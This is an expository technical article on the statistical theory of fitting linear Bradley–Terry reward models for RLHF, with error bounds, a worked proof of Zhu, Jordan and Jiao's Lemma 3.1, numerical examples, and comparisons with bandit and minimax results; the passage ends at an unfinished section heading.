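# Estimation error bounds for linear Bradley–Terry reward models in RLHF

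## What is a linear Bradley–Terry reward model, and how is it fitted?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers gather prompts, sample two or more responses to each, and ask annotators which response they prefer. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a function that assigns each prompt–response pair a number, with higher numbers for responses people are more likely to choose. They then train the language model, called the "policy", to write responses with high rewards, usually with a penalty for diverging from the original model.

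OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for later RLHF training. OpenAI trained its reward model on about 33,000 prompts, and labelers ranked four to nine responses to each, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the leading models of 2026 go through many training rounds, but the most common reward model is still based on the Bradley–Terry model, the same statistical model of how people choose between options that OpenAI used.

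A reward fitted to a finite number of choices is an estimate, and a policy trained on it can go wrong wherever the estimate is wrong. The size of this error is easiest to analyse when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

### The linear reward

Write s for a prompt and a for a response. A feature map φ turns the pair into a list of d numbers, and the linear reward is

r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a),

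where θ is a vector of d unknown weights and θ* denotes its true value. In Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, the source of much of the theory that follows, φ comes from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. The network reads the prompt and the response, and its final hidden state is a vector. A "linear head" multiplies each entry of that vector by a weight and adds up the results. If developers freeze the network and train only the head, the reward is exactly linear in θ.

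The number of features is then the width of the network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, lists widths of 768 for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

Suppose that a reward model uses two features, the number of correct claims in a response and the number of worked examples, and that annotators have compared four pairs of responses. The last column gives the feature difference x, which is the first response's features minus the second's.

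| Comparison | First response | Second response | Feature difference x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

### From choices to logistic regression

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a positive strength and sets its chance of winning equal to its share of the pair's total strength. With exp(r) as the strength, the probability that response a beats response b is

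P(a beats b) = exp(r(s,a)) / (exp(r(s,a)) + exp(r(s,b))) = σ(r(s,a) − r(s,b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. (Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(s,a)) gives the second form.) Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. For a sense of scale, InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap, and all labelers shared one reward, that rate of agreement would correspond to a gap of about 1.6.

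With a linear reward, the difference r(s,a) − r(s,b) is simply θ·x. Let y_i be 1 if the annotator chose the first response in comparison i and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of n independent choices is

ℓ(θ) = Σ_i ( y_i log σ(θ·x_i) + (1 − y_i) log σ(−θ·x_i) ).

This is the log-likelihood of a logistic regression with x_i as the predictors and y_i as the outcome. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the use of a linear combination of features in Bradley–Terry models to Springall in 1973, and the treatment of these models as logistic regression to Böckenholt in 1988.

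The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the θ that maximizes ℓ. The gradient of ℓ is Σ_i (y_i − σ(θ·x_i)) x_i, so each comparison contributes its feature difference x_i, weighted by the gap between the observed choice and the predicted probability. The Hessian is −Σ_i σ′(θ·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ, where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the logistic function and never exceeds 1/4. Since σ′ is always positive, ℓ is concave. Every local maximum is therefore global, and any standard optimizer that converges will reach a global maximum.

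Ordinary logistic regression also has an intercept, a constant added to θ·x. The plain Bradley–Terry model has none, because swapping the two responses must turn a probability p into 1 − p, and a constant would break that symmetry. Sports statisticians add one to represent home advantage. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits that version to Davidson and Beaver in 1977 and treats it more generally as an "order effect". In RLHF, the constant would measure a tendency to pick the response shown first.

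The likelihood does not always have a maximum. Suppose that in all four comparisons of the table the annotator picks the response with more correct claims. Then θ = (t, 0) ranks every chosen response above its rival for any positive t, and the likelihood keeps increasing as t grows. Statisticians call this separation, and it can also happen in large datasets. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, proved that with Gaussian predictors and coin-flip labels, a large logistic regression has a maximum-likelihood estimate only if the observations outnumber the features by about two to one, with or without an intercept. The required ratio is higher when the labels depend more strongly on the predictors. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, this would mean at least about 8,200 comparisons, but that is only a rough guide because real hidden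 states are unlikely to be Gaussian. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by searching only among parameters of length at most B, where a maximum always exists.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Choices between responses depend only on reward differences, so adding a quantity c(s) that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect comparisons under that prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of responses within each prompt all stay the same. In a model trained by regression on numerical ratings, by contrast, the ratings determine the reward level for each prompt. InstructGPT's developers fixed part of the level by convention, shifting their reward so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. The level makes no difference to a policy that only has to choose among responses to a given prompt.

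With a linear reward, the same indeterminacy occurs along certain directions in the space of θ. Let u be a direction with u·x_i = 0 for every comparison i. Then θ and θ + tu give the observed choices the same probabilities for any number t, so more labels on those pairs cannot distinguish them. In the example, the second entry of x_i is zero for the first three comparisons. With only those three, the likelihood would be the same whether the weight on worked examples was 5 or −5.

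How much this matters depends on why the differences are zero. Zhu and colleagues give a case with one prompt and two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both responses, so its weight can never affect the choice between them. But responses can differ in how many worked examples they contain, although the responses within each of the first three pairs did not. A policy may later have to choose between two responses that differ in this way, with no evidence about that weight. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that in RLHF data generally, learned rewards support comparisons only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. The number of comparisons also matters, because the feature differences from n comparisons span at most n dimensions. Fewer than 4,096 comparisons must therefore leave some direction of a 4,096-feature reward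 undetermined.

Zhu and colleagues also require the entries of θ to sum to zero, "to ensure the identifiability". This condition suits the classical problem, where each item has its own weight and adding the same constant to every weight changes no comparison. It is an odd choice for general features, because the all-ones direction has no special status among hidden states. If the feature differences already span all d dimensions, the condition is unnecessary and can exclude the true parameter.

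### The data covariance and the data norm

Between the directions that comparisons fix well and those they miss entirely lie many that they touch only lightly. The data covariance records all of this in one matrix:

Σ_D = (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ.

The diagonal entries of Σ_D are the average squared differences in each feature, and the off-diagonal entries show which features differed together. Unlike an ordinary covariance matrix, Σ_D is computed without subtracting the mean. Swapping the two responses in a pair flips the sign of x but leaves x xᵀ unchanged, so the order in which the responses are presented doesn't affect Σ_D. Σ_D also doesn't depend on the labels, so a developer can compute it before collecting any.

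For the first three comparisons, the average squared difference in correct claims is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2, and every other entry of the matrix is zero. Adding the fourth comparison changes the entry for correct claims to 7/4 = 1.75 and makes each of the other three entries 1/4 = 0.25.

The data norm of a vector v is

‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀ Σ_D v) = √( (1/n) Σ_i (v·x_i)² ).

If v is the error θ̂ − θ*, then v·x_i is the error in the estimated reward difference for pair i. The data norm of v is the root mean square of these errors over the pairs in the dataset.

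Say the true weights are θ* = (1, 0.5), and compare two estimates. The estimate (1.2, 1.5) misses by v = (0.2, 1.0), mostly in the weight on worked examples. Over the four comparisons v·x comes to 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and 1.2. The mean of the squares is 0.42, so the data norm is 0.65. The matrix gives the same result: 1.75·0.04 + 2·0.25·0.2 + 0.25·1 = 0.42. The estimate (2.0, 0.7) misses by (1.0, 0.2), mostly in the weight on correct claims. Its squared errors average 1.86 and its data norm is 1.36. Both errors have the same ordinary length, about 1.02, yet one has twice the data norm of the other because the comparisons varied so much more in correct claims. With the first three comparisons alone, an error of any size in the second weight would have a data norm of zero. (Strictly, then, it is a semi-norm.)

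### The assumptions behind the bounds

The results on estimation error in the following sections start from these conditions:

1. The feature map φ is known and does not change during fitting.
2. The true reward is linear in those features, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with that reward.
3. No feature vector is longer than L and the parameter is no longer than B, so no reward difference exceeds 2LB in size.
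4. Given the pairs shown to annotators, the labels are independent of one another.

Reward models are not usually trained with the features φ held fixed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's features could also change during reward training, and say they hold φ fixed to keep the analysis simple. The theory therefore covers only the last layer of a reward model, or the whole model if no other layer is trained.

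There is little evidence on how much accuracy is lost by freezing the features. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested a linear reward against a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on Anthropic-HH, a public set of human choices between assistant replies. The linear reward predicted 66% of the choices and GPT-2 predicted 62%, though GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is a weak baseline. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) gives a more informative comparison, because both of its rewards use the same frozen features, the hidden states of a 2.6-billion-parameter model. A linear probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, and a small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%, so the linear restriction lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. These figures come from a corrected evaluation, which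 replaced far higher ones in earlier versions of the paper. Even a perfect reward would not reach 100% accuracy, since under the Bradley–Terry model people sometimes choose the lower-reward response.

Bounding the rewards matters because the sigmoid σ flattens at large reward gaps. When one response wins nearly every time, another label on the same pair does little to distinguish a reward gap of 6 from one of 9. The error bound therefore has to account for the smallest slope of σ over the permitted range of gaps.

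Comparisons are not independent when developers split a ranking into pairs. InstructGPT's developers found that comparisons from the same ranking were so correlated that shuffling them all into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch element. Models of whole rankings, such as Plackett–Luce, handle this dependence directly. Differences in taste among annotators also make the second condition less plausible, since it allows for only one true reward.

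### Errors in the parameter, in reward differences and in the policy

"Error" can mean three things here, and an estimate may have a small error in one sense and a large error in another. The parameter error is θ̂ − θ*. The error in a reward difference is (θ̂ − θ*)·x for a particular pair, which need not be in the dataset. The policy's error is its suboptimality, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one, both under the true reward.

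A greedy policy always takes the response with the highest estimated reward. Under the two estimates above, it chooses differently between a response with three correct claims and no examples, (3, 0), and one with a single correct claim and three examples, (1, 3). Under the true weights, the rewards are 3 and 2.5, so the first response is better by 0.5. The estimate (1.2, 1.5) puts the first response behind by 2.1, an error of 2.6 in the reward difference, which is four times the estimate's data norm. The policy therefore picks the worse response and loses 0.5 in reward. The estimate (2.0, 0.7) has the larger data norm and overstates the gap by 1.4, but it puts the first response ahead by 1.9, so the policy chooses correctly and loses no reward.

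The same mismatch occurs with real models. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear heads on frozen vision-language features and found that higher accuracy on preference pairs does not always improve best-of-N selection, where a system samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Retraining on verified outputs from the policy itself improved image caption selection but lowered benchmark accuracy.

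## How large is the error of the maximum-likelihood reward estimate?

With d features and n comparisons, the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate in the data norm is at most of order √(d/n)/γ, where γ shrinks quickly as the possible reward gaps grow. Zhu and colleagues prove this as Lemma 3.1, and their guarantees for policies build on it. The proof is short enough to give in full, and it shows where the bound is loose. This looseness matters because a reward model with thousands of features can need a very large number of comparisons before the bound is informative.

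### The bound

Fix the pairs of responses and treat only the annotators' choices as random. Under the four assumptions listed earlier, for any λ > 0, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ_D+λI} ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

For a vector v, the square of the norm on the left is ‖v‖_Σ² + λ|v|², where ‖v‖_Σ is the data norm and |v| is the ordinary length. When λ is close to zero, the left side is approximately the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward differences over the collected pairs.

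The other symbols are as follows:

- d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons.
- δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, for example 0.05.
- B is the limit on the length of θ, which the fitting procedure also respects.
- γ is the curvature floor, the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed range of reward differences.
- λ is any positive number. It has no role in fitting, so the estimate θ̂ is the same whatever λ is.
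- C is a constant that does not depend on the dataset, the features or any of the other symbols. Zhu and colleagues leave its value open.

When λ is negligible, the bound falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

### The curvature floor

The slope of the logistic function at a reward gap z is

σ′(z) = 1/(2 + exp(z) + exp(−z)).

Adding 0.1 to a response's reward raises its chance of being preferred by 2.5 percentage points when the two responses start with equal rewards, but by only 0.025 points when their rewards already differ by 6.

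With feature vectors no longer than L, reward differences stay within 2LB in size, and the smallest slope over that range is

γ = 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)).

The lemma as printed has exp(LB) and exp(−LB) instead. This looks like a slip, because the proof in the appendix requires 2LB and the paper's theorem on rankings split into pairs also uses 2LB. The printed version would be right if L limited the length of feature differences instead of single feature vectors. For L = B = 1, it gives γ = 0.197 instead of 0.105, which nearly halves the bound. All numbers below use the proof's version.

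### The proof

Let f(θ) = −ℓ(θ)/n be the average loss per comparison, g its gradient at the true parameter θ*, Δ = θ̂ − θ* the estimation error, and A = Σ_D + λI. The loss curves upward, and it is no higher at θ̂ than at θ*. So θ̂ can be far from θ* only if the loss slopes steeply at θ*, and any slope there comes from chance in the annotators' choices. Each part of this argument becomes an inequality in the proof.

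The curvature comes first. The Hessian of f is (1/n) Σ_i σ′(θ·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ, so for any vector v and any permitted θ,

vᵀ∇²f(θ)v = (1/n) Σ_i σ′(θ·x_i)(v·x_i)² ≥ γ‖v‖_Σ².

The permitted parameters form a convex set, which means that the straight line from θ* to θ̂ stays inside it and the floor γ applies all the way along. A second-order Taylor expansion along that line gives

f(θ̂) ≥ f(θ*) + g·Δ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖_Σ².

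Zhu and colleagues leave out the factor of ½ at this step, which affects only the constant C.

Next comes the optimality of the estimate. The true parameter is one of the candidates in the search, so f(θ̂) ≤ f(θ*). Combining this with the previous line leaves

(γ/2)‖Δ‖_Σ² ≤ −g·Δ.

If the optimizer stops at a loss up to ε above the minimum, this adds ε to the right-hand side and increases the final bound by at most √(2ε/γ). With γ = 0.105 and ε = 0.001, the increase is at most 0.14.

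The right-hand side still mixes the noise g with the error Δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the vectors A^(−1/2)g and A^(1/2)Δ, separates them:

−g·Δ ≤ ‖g‖_{A⁻¹} ‖Δ‖_A, where ‖g‖_{A⁻¹} = √(gᵀA⁻¹g).

A is invertible because λ is positive. Its inverse gives more weight to the gradient's components in directions where the comparisons varied little, because noise in those directions can move the estimate furthest.

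What remains is to limit the size of the gradient. Let V_i = y_i − σ(θ*·x_i), the gap between the choice in comparison i and its true probability. Then g = −(1/n) Σ_i V_i x_i. In the first comparison of the earlier table, for example, the true reward difference was 2, so V_1 is 0.12 with probability 88% and −0.88 with probability 12%, and it averages zero. Every V_i averages zero in the same way, provided that the Bradley–Terry model holds. Stack the feature differences as the rows of a matrix X and the V_i in a vector V. The squared size of the gradient becomes

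‖g‖²_{A⁻¹} = VᵀMV, with M = XA⁻¹Xᵀ/n².

This is a quadratic form in the noise, and its typical size depends on the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries. If s_1, …, s_d are the eigenvalues of the data covariance Σ_D, then

tr(M) = (1/n) Σ_j s_j/(s_j + λ) ≤ d/n,

because each of the d fractions is at most 1. So n noisy labels enter the error only through d directions, and each direction contributes at most 1/n. For the four comparisons of the earlier table, with λ close to zero, the trace is 2/4 = 0.5. The fourth comparison contributes half of it, because it was the only one in which the number of worked examples differed.

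A bound that holds with high probability also needs a limit on how far VᵀMV can rise above its average. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, supply one. A random variable is sub-Gaussian with parameter s if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. For a vector of independent, mean-zero variables of this kind, with probability at least 1 − δ,

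VᵀMV ≤ s² ( tr(M) + 2√(tr(M²) log(1/δ)) + 2‖M‖ log(1/δ) ),

where ‖M‖ is the largest eigenvalue of M. Each V_i lies between −1 and 1, so s = 1 is safe. The eigenvalues of M are at most 1/n, and tr(M²) is at most d/n². Putting these in gives

‖g‖²_{A⁻¹} ≤ (d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ))/n ≤ 3(d + log(1/δ))/n.

This step relies on the labels being independent, which is why pairs taken from one ranking need separate treatment.

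The last step is to solve for the error. So far the left-hand side has the data norm of Δ and the right-hand side has its norm under A. Adding (γ/2)λ|Δ|² to both sides makes the norms match. Neither θ̂ nor θ* is longer than B, so |Δ| is at most 2B, and after multiplying through by 2/γ,

‖Δ‖_A² ≤ (2/γ)‖g‖_{A⁻¹} ‖Δ‖_A + 4λB².

Any number z with z² ≤ az + b, where a and b are not negative, satisfies z ≤ a + √b. Therefore

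‖Δ‖_A ≤ (2/γ)‖g‖_{A⁻¹} + 2B√λ.

Inserting the limit on the gradient and collecting both terms under one square root gives the lemma, with C a little under 5.

The proof uses the tail inequality only once, for a single random vector. Many proofs have to control the noise at every candidate parameter, or after every new observation. They use a union bound, which sums the separate probabilities of failure and adds terms, often logarithmic, to the final result. This proof only has to control the gradient noise at θ*, because the loss is convex. It also doesn't need a bound after every observation, because the pairs are fixed before the annotators label them and the result covers a single sample size.

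### A numerical example

Take a reward model on the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, with n = 100,000 comparisons, L = B = 1 and δ = 0.05. Then γ is 0.105, log(1/δ) is 3.0, and

(4,096 + 3)/(0.105² × 100,000) ≈ 3.72.

With C = 1 and a negligible λ, the bound is the square root of this, about 1.9. The confidence level hardly changes the bound, because d is much larger than log(1/δ). Lowering the chance of failure from one in twenty to one in a million raises the bound from 1.928 to 1.931.

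An error of 1.9 is large for this model. True and estimated reward differences both lie between −2 and 2, so the error can never exceed 4. A better benchmark is the estimate that sets every weight to zero, which needs no data and has an error of at most 2. By this formula, 100,000 comparisons guarantee almost no improvement over collecting none. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.5 would take about 1.5 million comparisons, and guaranteeing at most 0.1 would take about 37 million.

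C = 1 is a reasonable choice when λ is negligible. The two possible values of V_i are 1 apart, and a mean-zero variable with that range is sub-Gaussian with s = ½. With this s and the tail inequality's original terms, the proof above gives a bound of 1.98 for this example. A variant of the proof replaces f(θ̂) ≤ f(θ*) with ∇f(θ̂)·(θ* − θ̂) ≥ 0, which holds at the minimum of a convex loss over a convex set. This removes the ½ from the curvature step and halves the bound to 0.99, which does improve on ignoring the labels.

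Larger reward gaps have a much stronger effect than any of these refinements. In the table, d, n, δ and C are the same as before, and only the product LB changes.

| LB | Largest reward gap | Chance that the better response wins at that gap | γ | Bound | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 11.5 | 8 |
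| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 82 | 12 |

In the last two rows, the bound exceeds the largest possible error, so it is uninformative. The number of comparisons needed for a given bound grows as 1/γ². Raising LB from 1 to 2 multiplies that number by about 35, although the better response's win rate in the most lopsided pair rises only from 88% to 98%. The increase is this large because the proof assumes that every comparison has the largest possible gap.

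### What λ does

Bounding the error on the collected pairs does not require λ. The gradient is a linear combination of the feature differences x_i, so it has no component in directions that the comparisons miss, and the proof works with λ = 0 even when Σ_D has no inverse. λ becomes useful when a policy has to choose between responses that differ in one of those missed directions. The data norm does not limit errors in them, so the bound needs the norm under Σ_D + λI, which limits errors in every direction.

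That limit can be an empty one. Suppose that annotators made only the first three comparisons of the earlier table, where the number of worked examples never differed, and let t be the error in the weight on worked examples. If that is the only error, its norm under Σ_D + λI is √λ|t|, and the last line of the proof gives

|t| ≤ (2/γ)‖g‖_{A⁻¹}/√λ + 2B.

But |t| is at most 2B, because both parameters have length at most B. More labels on the same pairs shrink the first term and leave the second unchanged. The λB² in the lemma accounts for such directions, where we know only the assumed limit on the length of θ.

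Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n) as a default. This makes the two terms under the square root equal and raises the bound by a factor of √2, so the rate in n stays the same. But in the example above it gives λ = 3.7, which would outweigh the data in practically every direction. The eigenvalues of Σ_D sum to the average squared length of the feature differences, which is at most 4, so the 4,096 eigenvalues average at most 0.001. The suggested λ would fall to 0.001 only with nearly 400 million comparisons.

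A moderate λ can improve the guarantee even for the error on the collected pairs. The proof replaced the sum of the fractions s_j/(s_j + λ) with d, but directions with eigenvalues far below λ add almost nothing to that sum. The eigenvalues add up to at most 4, so the sum is at most 4/λ. With λ = 0.03, it is at most about 133, while d is 4,096. Using s = ½ again, the noise term becomes 0.40 and the 2B√λ term is 0.35, for a total of 0.75, compared with 1.98 for a negligible λ. This bound does not depend on the number of features, but even with the best λ for each sample size it falls only as n to the power −¼, so the original bound is smaller once there are enough comparisons.

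### A simulation

Zhu and colleagues tested the lemma on an artificial problem with three features. They varied the number of comparisons n from 10 to 500 and repeated each setting 100 times. The maximum-likelihood estimate's error, measured in the data norm, shrank towards zero as n grew, as the lemma predicts.

The design makes this an easy test because one pair of responses appears in n − 1 of the comparisons and a second pair appears only once. The responses in the first pair differ in one feature, those in the second pair differ in another, and no comparison involves the third. The weight on the second pair's feature is therefore estimated from a single label, so its estimate does not improve as n grows. Since the fitted weights must sum to zero and have length at most 2, the error in that weight cannot exceed about 2.6. The second pair makes up only 1/n of the dataset, so at n = 500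 this error would add at most 0.12 to the data norm. The data norm shrinks partly because the data contain so little about the weight that remains wrong. Zhu and colleagues use the same problem to show that a policy can fail while the data norm of the error goes to zero.

The simulation also shows how much the bound depends on how γ is computed. The longest feature vector has length √2 and B is 2, so the formula gives γ = 0.0035. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound at n = 500 is about 32, although the error cannot exceed 11.3. The feature differences in this dataset all have length 1, however, and the curvature step of the proof requires the floor only for the pairs that the annotators compared. Computing γ from those pairs gives γ = 0.105 and a bound of 1.04. A developer can do the same with real data, since the lengths of the feature differences are known before labelling begins.

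### Earlier bounds from bandit problems

Bounds of this kind first appeared in work on bandits, problems in which an algorithm picks an option in each round, sees only that option's outcome, and tries to do well over all the rounds. In a logistic bandit, the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a user clicks on an advertisement, and the probability of a yes is σ(θ·x). In a dueling bandit, the algorithm picks two options and learns which one wins, so x is the difference between their features, as in RLHF.

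In *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) define κ as the largest value of 1/σ′, so κ is 1/γ in the notation used here. They point out that κ is at least the exponential of the largest absolute reward, and that a click probability of one in a thousand already makes κ about 1,000. The older analyses they review give a confidence set (a region that contains θ* with high probability) whose radius is proportional to κ. Lemma 3.1 has the same dependence on κ through its factor of 1/γ.

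Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, carried this confidence set over to preferences. After t comparisons its radius is 2κβ_t, where

β_t = √λ W + √( log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + tB/(κλd)) ).

In this formula, W and B bound the lengths of the parameter and the features, and λ is the strength of a penalty that the estimator actually uses in fitting. The norm here sums x xᵀ over the comparisons, whereas Σ_D averages it, so dividing by √n puts the radius on the scale of Lemma 3.1. For the numerical example above, with λ = 1, the rescaled radius is about 6.2, compared with 1.9 from Lemma 3.1. Most of the difference comes from the factor of 2 in front and from the term 2d log(1 + tB/(κλd)), which replaces d and grows with the number of comparisons.

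The bandit bound has an extra logarithm, but it covers more situations. A bandit algorithm chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, so the feature differences depend on past labels, and the algorithm needs a confidence set that is valid in every round at once. Zhu and colleagues can drop the logarithm because their pairs do not depend on the labels and their sample size is fixed. In multi-round RLHF, developers may train a policy on the first round of labels and then sample new responses from it, which makes the second round's pairs depend on the first round's labels. Lemma 3.1 still applies to the second round alone, since annotators label those pairs afresh. For an estimate fitted to both rounds together, the bandit bound is safer.

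Faury and colleagues also weakened the dependence on κ. They replaced the sum of x xᵀ with one that weights each term by the slope σ′(θ·x) at that comparison, so one lopsided pair no longer determines how all the others are treated. This works because the slope of the logistic function changes by a factor of at most exp(|z_1 − z_2|) between two reward gaps z_1 and z_2, a property that *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) restates for a more recent bandit analysis. Faury and colleagues used it to reduce the factor κ in their bound on prediction errors to √κ, but the new bound has an added factor that grows with the permitted length of θ. For the LB = 3 row of the table, κ is about 405 and √κ is about 20.

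### Comparisons of whole trajectories

Annotators sometimes compare whole trajectories, such as two conversations with several turns each. If a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards of its H steps, x becomes the difference between the summed features, and the same proof applies. Zhu and colleagues obtain the same bound, except that reward differences can now reach 2HLB and the floor drops to γ = 1/(2 + exp(2HLB) + exp(−2HLB)). (Their statement of this lemma omits exp(2HLB), which would make γ larger than 1/4, the logistic function's maximum slope. It also has d log(1/δ) where the proof has d + log(1/δ).) With L = B = 1 and five steps, γ is about 0.000045 and the bound is about 2,300 times larger than for single responses. Pacchiano and colleagues allow any feature map for a whole trajectory, with summed features as a special case. If the whole trajectory's feature vector has a fixed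 maximum norm, the floor no longer depends on the number of steps.

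## Could another estimator do better, and how loose is the bound?

Without further assumptions about the reward, no estimator can improve on the √(d/n) rate in Lemma 3.1 by more than a constant factor. But the lemma's dependence on γ is looser than necessary. In large samples, the maximum-likelihood estimate has a data-norm error of at most about √(d/(γn)), which is smaller than the lemma's √d/(γ√n) by a factor of 1/√γ. That factor is about 3 when the largest reward gap is 2 and about 20 when it is 6.

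### The minimax lower bound

Lemma 3.1 gives an upper bound on the error of one estimator, while a minimax lower bound applies to every estimator. An estimator's worst-case error is its largest expected error over all possible true parameters, and the minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator achieves. The definition uses the worst case because an estimator that ignores the data and always returns (1, 0.5) has zero error when the true weights are (1, 0.5).

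Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a bound of this kind for a model without features, in which each of d items has its own weight. The feature difference for item j against item k has 1 in position j, −1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. If the items are the nodes of a graph and each comparison is an edge, Σ_D is the graph's Laplacian matrix divided by the number of comparisons. Each diagonal entry is the share of comparisons that involve that item, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the share of comparisons between those two items. They assumed that the weights sum to zero and lie between −B and B, and that a chain of comparisons links every two items.

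For the Bradley–Terry model, the theorem puts the minimax squared error in the data norm between a constant multiple of γd/n and a constant multiple of d/(γ²n), where γ is the curvature floor for gaps up to 2B. The maximum-likelihood estimate attains the upper limit. Both limits scale as d/n, but the ratio of the upper to the lower grows as 1/γ³ as γ shrinks.

The lower limit comes from a packing argument. Shah and colleagues construct a large set of candidate parameters that are far apart in the data norm but give the labels very similar distributions. If an estimator's error were small enough, the candidate nearest to its estimate would be the true one. No estimator can be that accurate if the labels contain too little information to identify the true candidate.

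To build the set, they start from strings of d zeros and ones. A standard result from coding theory supplies M strings, with M growing exponentially in d, such that every two differ in at least 1% of their positions. They multiply each string by (δ/√d)Σ_D^(−1/2), using only the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ_D. The distance between any two candidates in the data norm is then between 0.1δ and δ, whatever the graph. (Here δ is a distance, not a failure probability.)

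The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily one can distinguish two distributions using data. Fano's inequality implies that no procedure can reliably identify the correct one of M candidates unless the divergences between them are comparable to log M, which here is proportional to d. The divergence between two candidates' label distributions is at most a multiple of nδ². If δ² is a small enough multiple of d/n, no procedure can reliably identify the correct candidate, so the squared error must be at least of order d/n.

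Shah and colleagues allow a general class of choice models, and their bound on the divergence has a factor of 1/γ. The factor is unnecessary for the logistic function. Its slope never exceeds 1/4, so the divergence for one comparison is at most one eighth of the squared difference between the two candidates' reward gaps. Using this bound instead removes γ from the lower limit, which becomes a multiple of d/n.

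The values that Shah and colleagues choose make the multiple only about 0.00005, so the theorem establishes the rate but not the size of the error. The theorem also requires enough comparisons to keep every candidate within the limit B. With fewer comparisons, an estimator can reduce its error by using the limit.

The construction also works for general features, with d replaced by the number of directions that the comparisons span. A lower error is possible if most features are irrelevant. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) assumes that only k of the d weights are nonzero and finds a minimax squared error of order (k/n) log(d/k). If 100 of 4,096 features matter, k log(d/k) is 371, about one eleventh of d. The estimator that attains this rate is infeasible because it has to search every set of k features. Penalizing the sum of the absolute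 weights nearly attains it under a condition on Σ_D. Yao and colleagues report that sparse methods also predicted preferences better on language-model data, although there is no obvious reason for the weights on a network's hidden states to be sparse.

### How the comparison graph affects the Euclidean error

The data norm averages errors only over the pairs that annotators compared, so the rate d/n is the same for every connected graph. The Euclidean error, the ordinary length of θ̂ − θ*, depends strongly on the graph. Shah and colleagues bound its expected square by d/(λ₂n) times a factor that depends on γ, where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D.

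A complete graph, in which annotators compare every pair equally often, has λ₂ = 2/(d − 1). This gives a squared error of order d²/n, the best rate possible for any graph. In a path graph, where annotators compare each item only with its neighbours in some fixed order, λ₂ is of order 1/d³, and the worst-case squared error is between orders d³/n and d⁴/n.

Suppose 100 items have nearly equal rewards and annotators make 99,000 comparisons. If the comparisons form a path, each of the 99 neighbouring pairs gets 1,000 labels. The variance of an estimated reward difference from m near-even choices is about 4/m, so each neighbouring difference has a standard error of 0.063. The estimated difference between the two ends of the path is the sum of 99 such estimates, with a standard error of 0.63. If the comparisons form a complete graph, each pair gets only 20 labels, but indirect comparisons through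 the other 98 items reduce the standard error for every pair to 0.063. The data-norm error is the same in both designs, but the total squared error over the 100 weights is about 0.20 for the complete graph and 6.7 for the path.

A design can avoid this problem with few distinct pairs. In a star, annotators compare every other item with one central item, so there are only d − 1 distinct pairs, yet the squared error is still of order d²/n. A barbell, made of two complete graphs joined by one edge, has many more pairs but the same poor bounds as the path. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the complete and star graphs had the lowest errors and the path and barbell the highest.

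They conjecture that the minimax squared error is proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ_D, divided by n. For a path, this sum is (d − 1)(d² − 1)/6, so the minimax rate would be d³/n if the conjecture holds.

### Fisher information and the large-sample error

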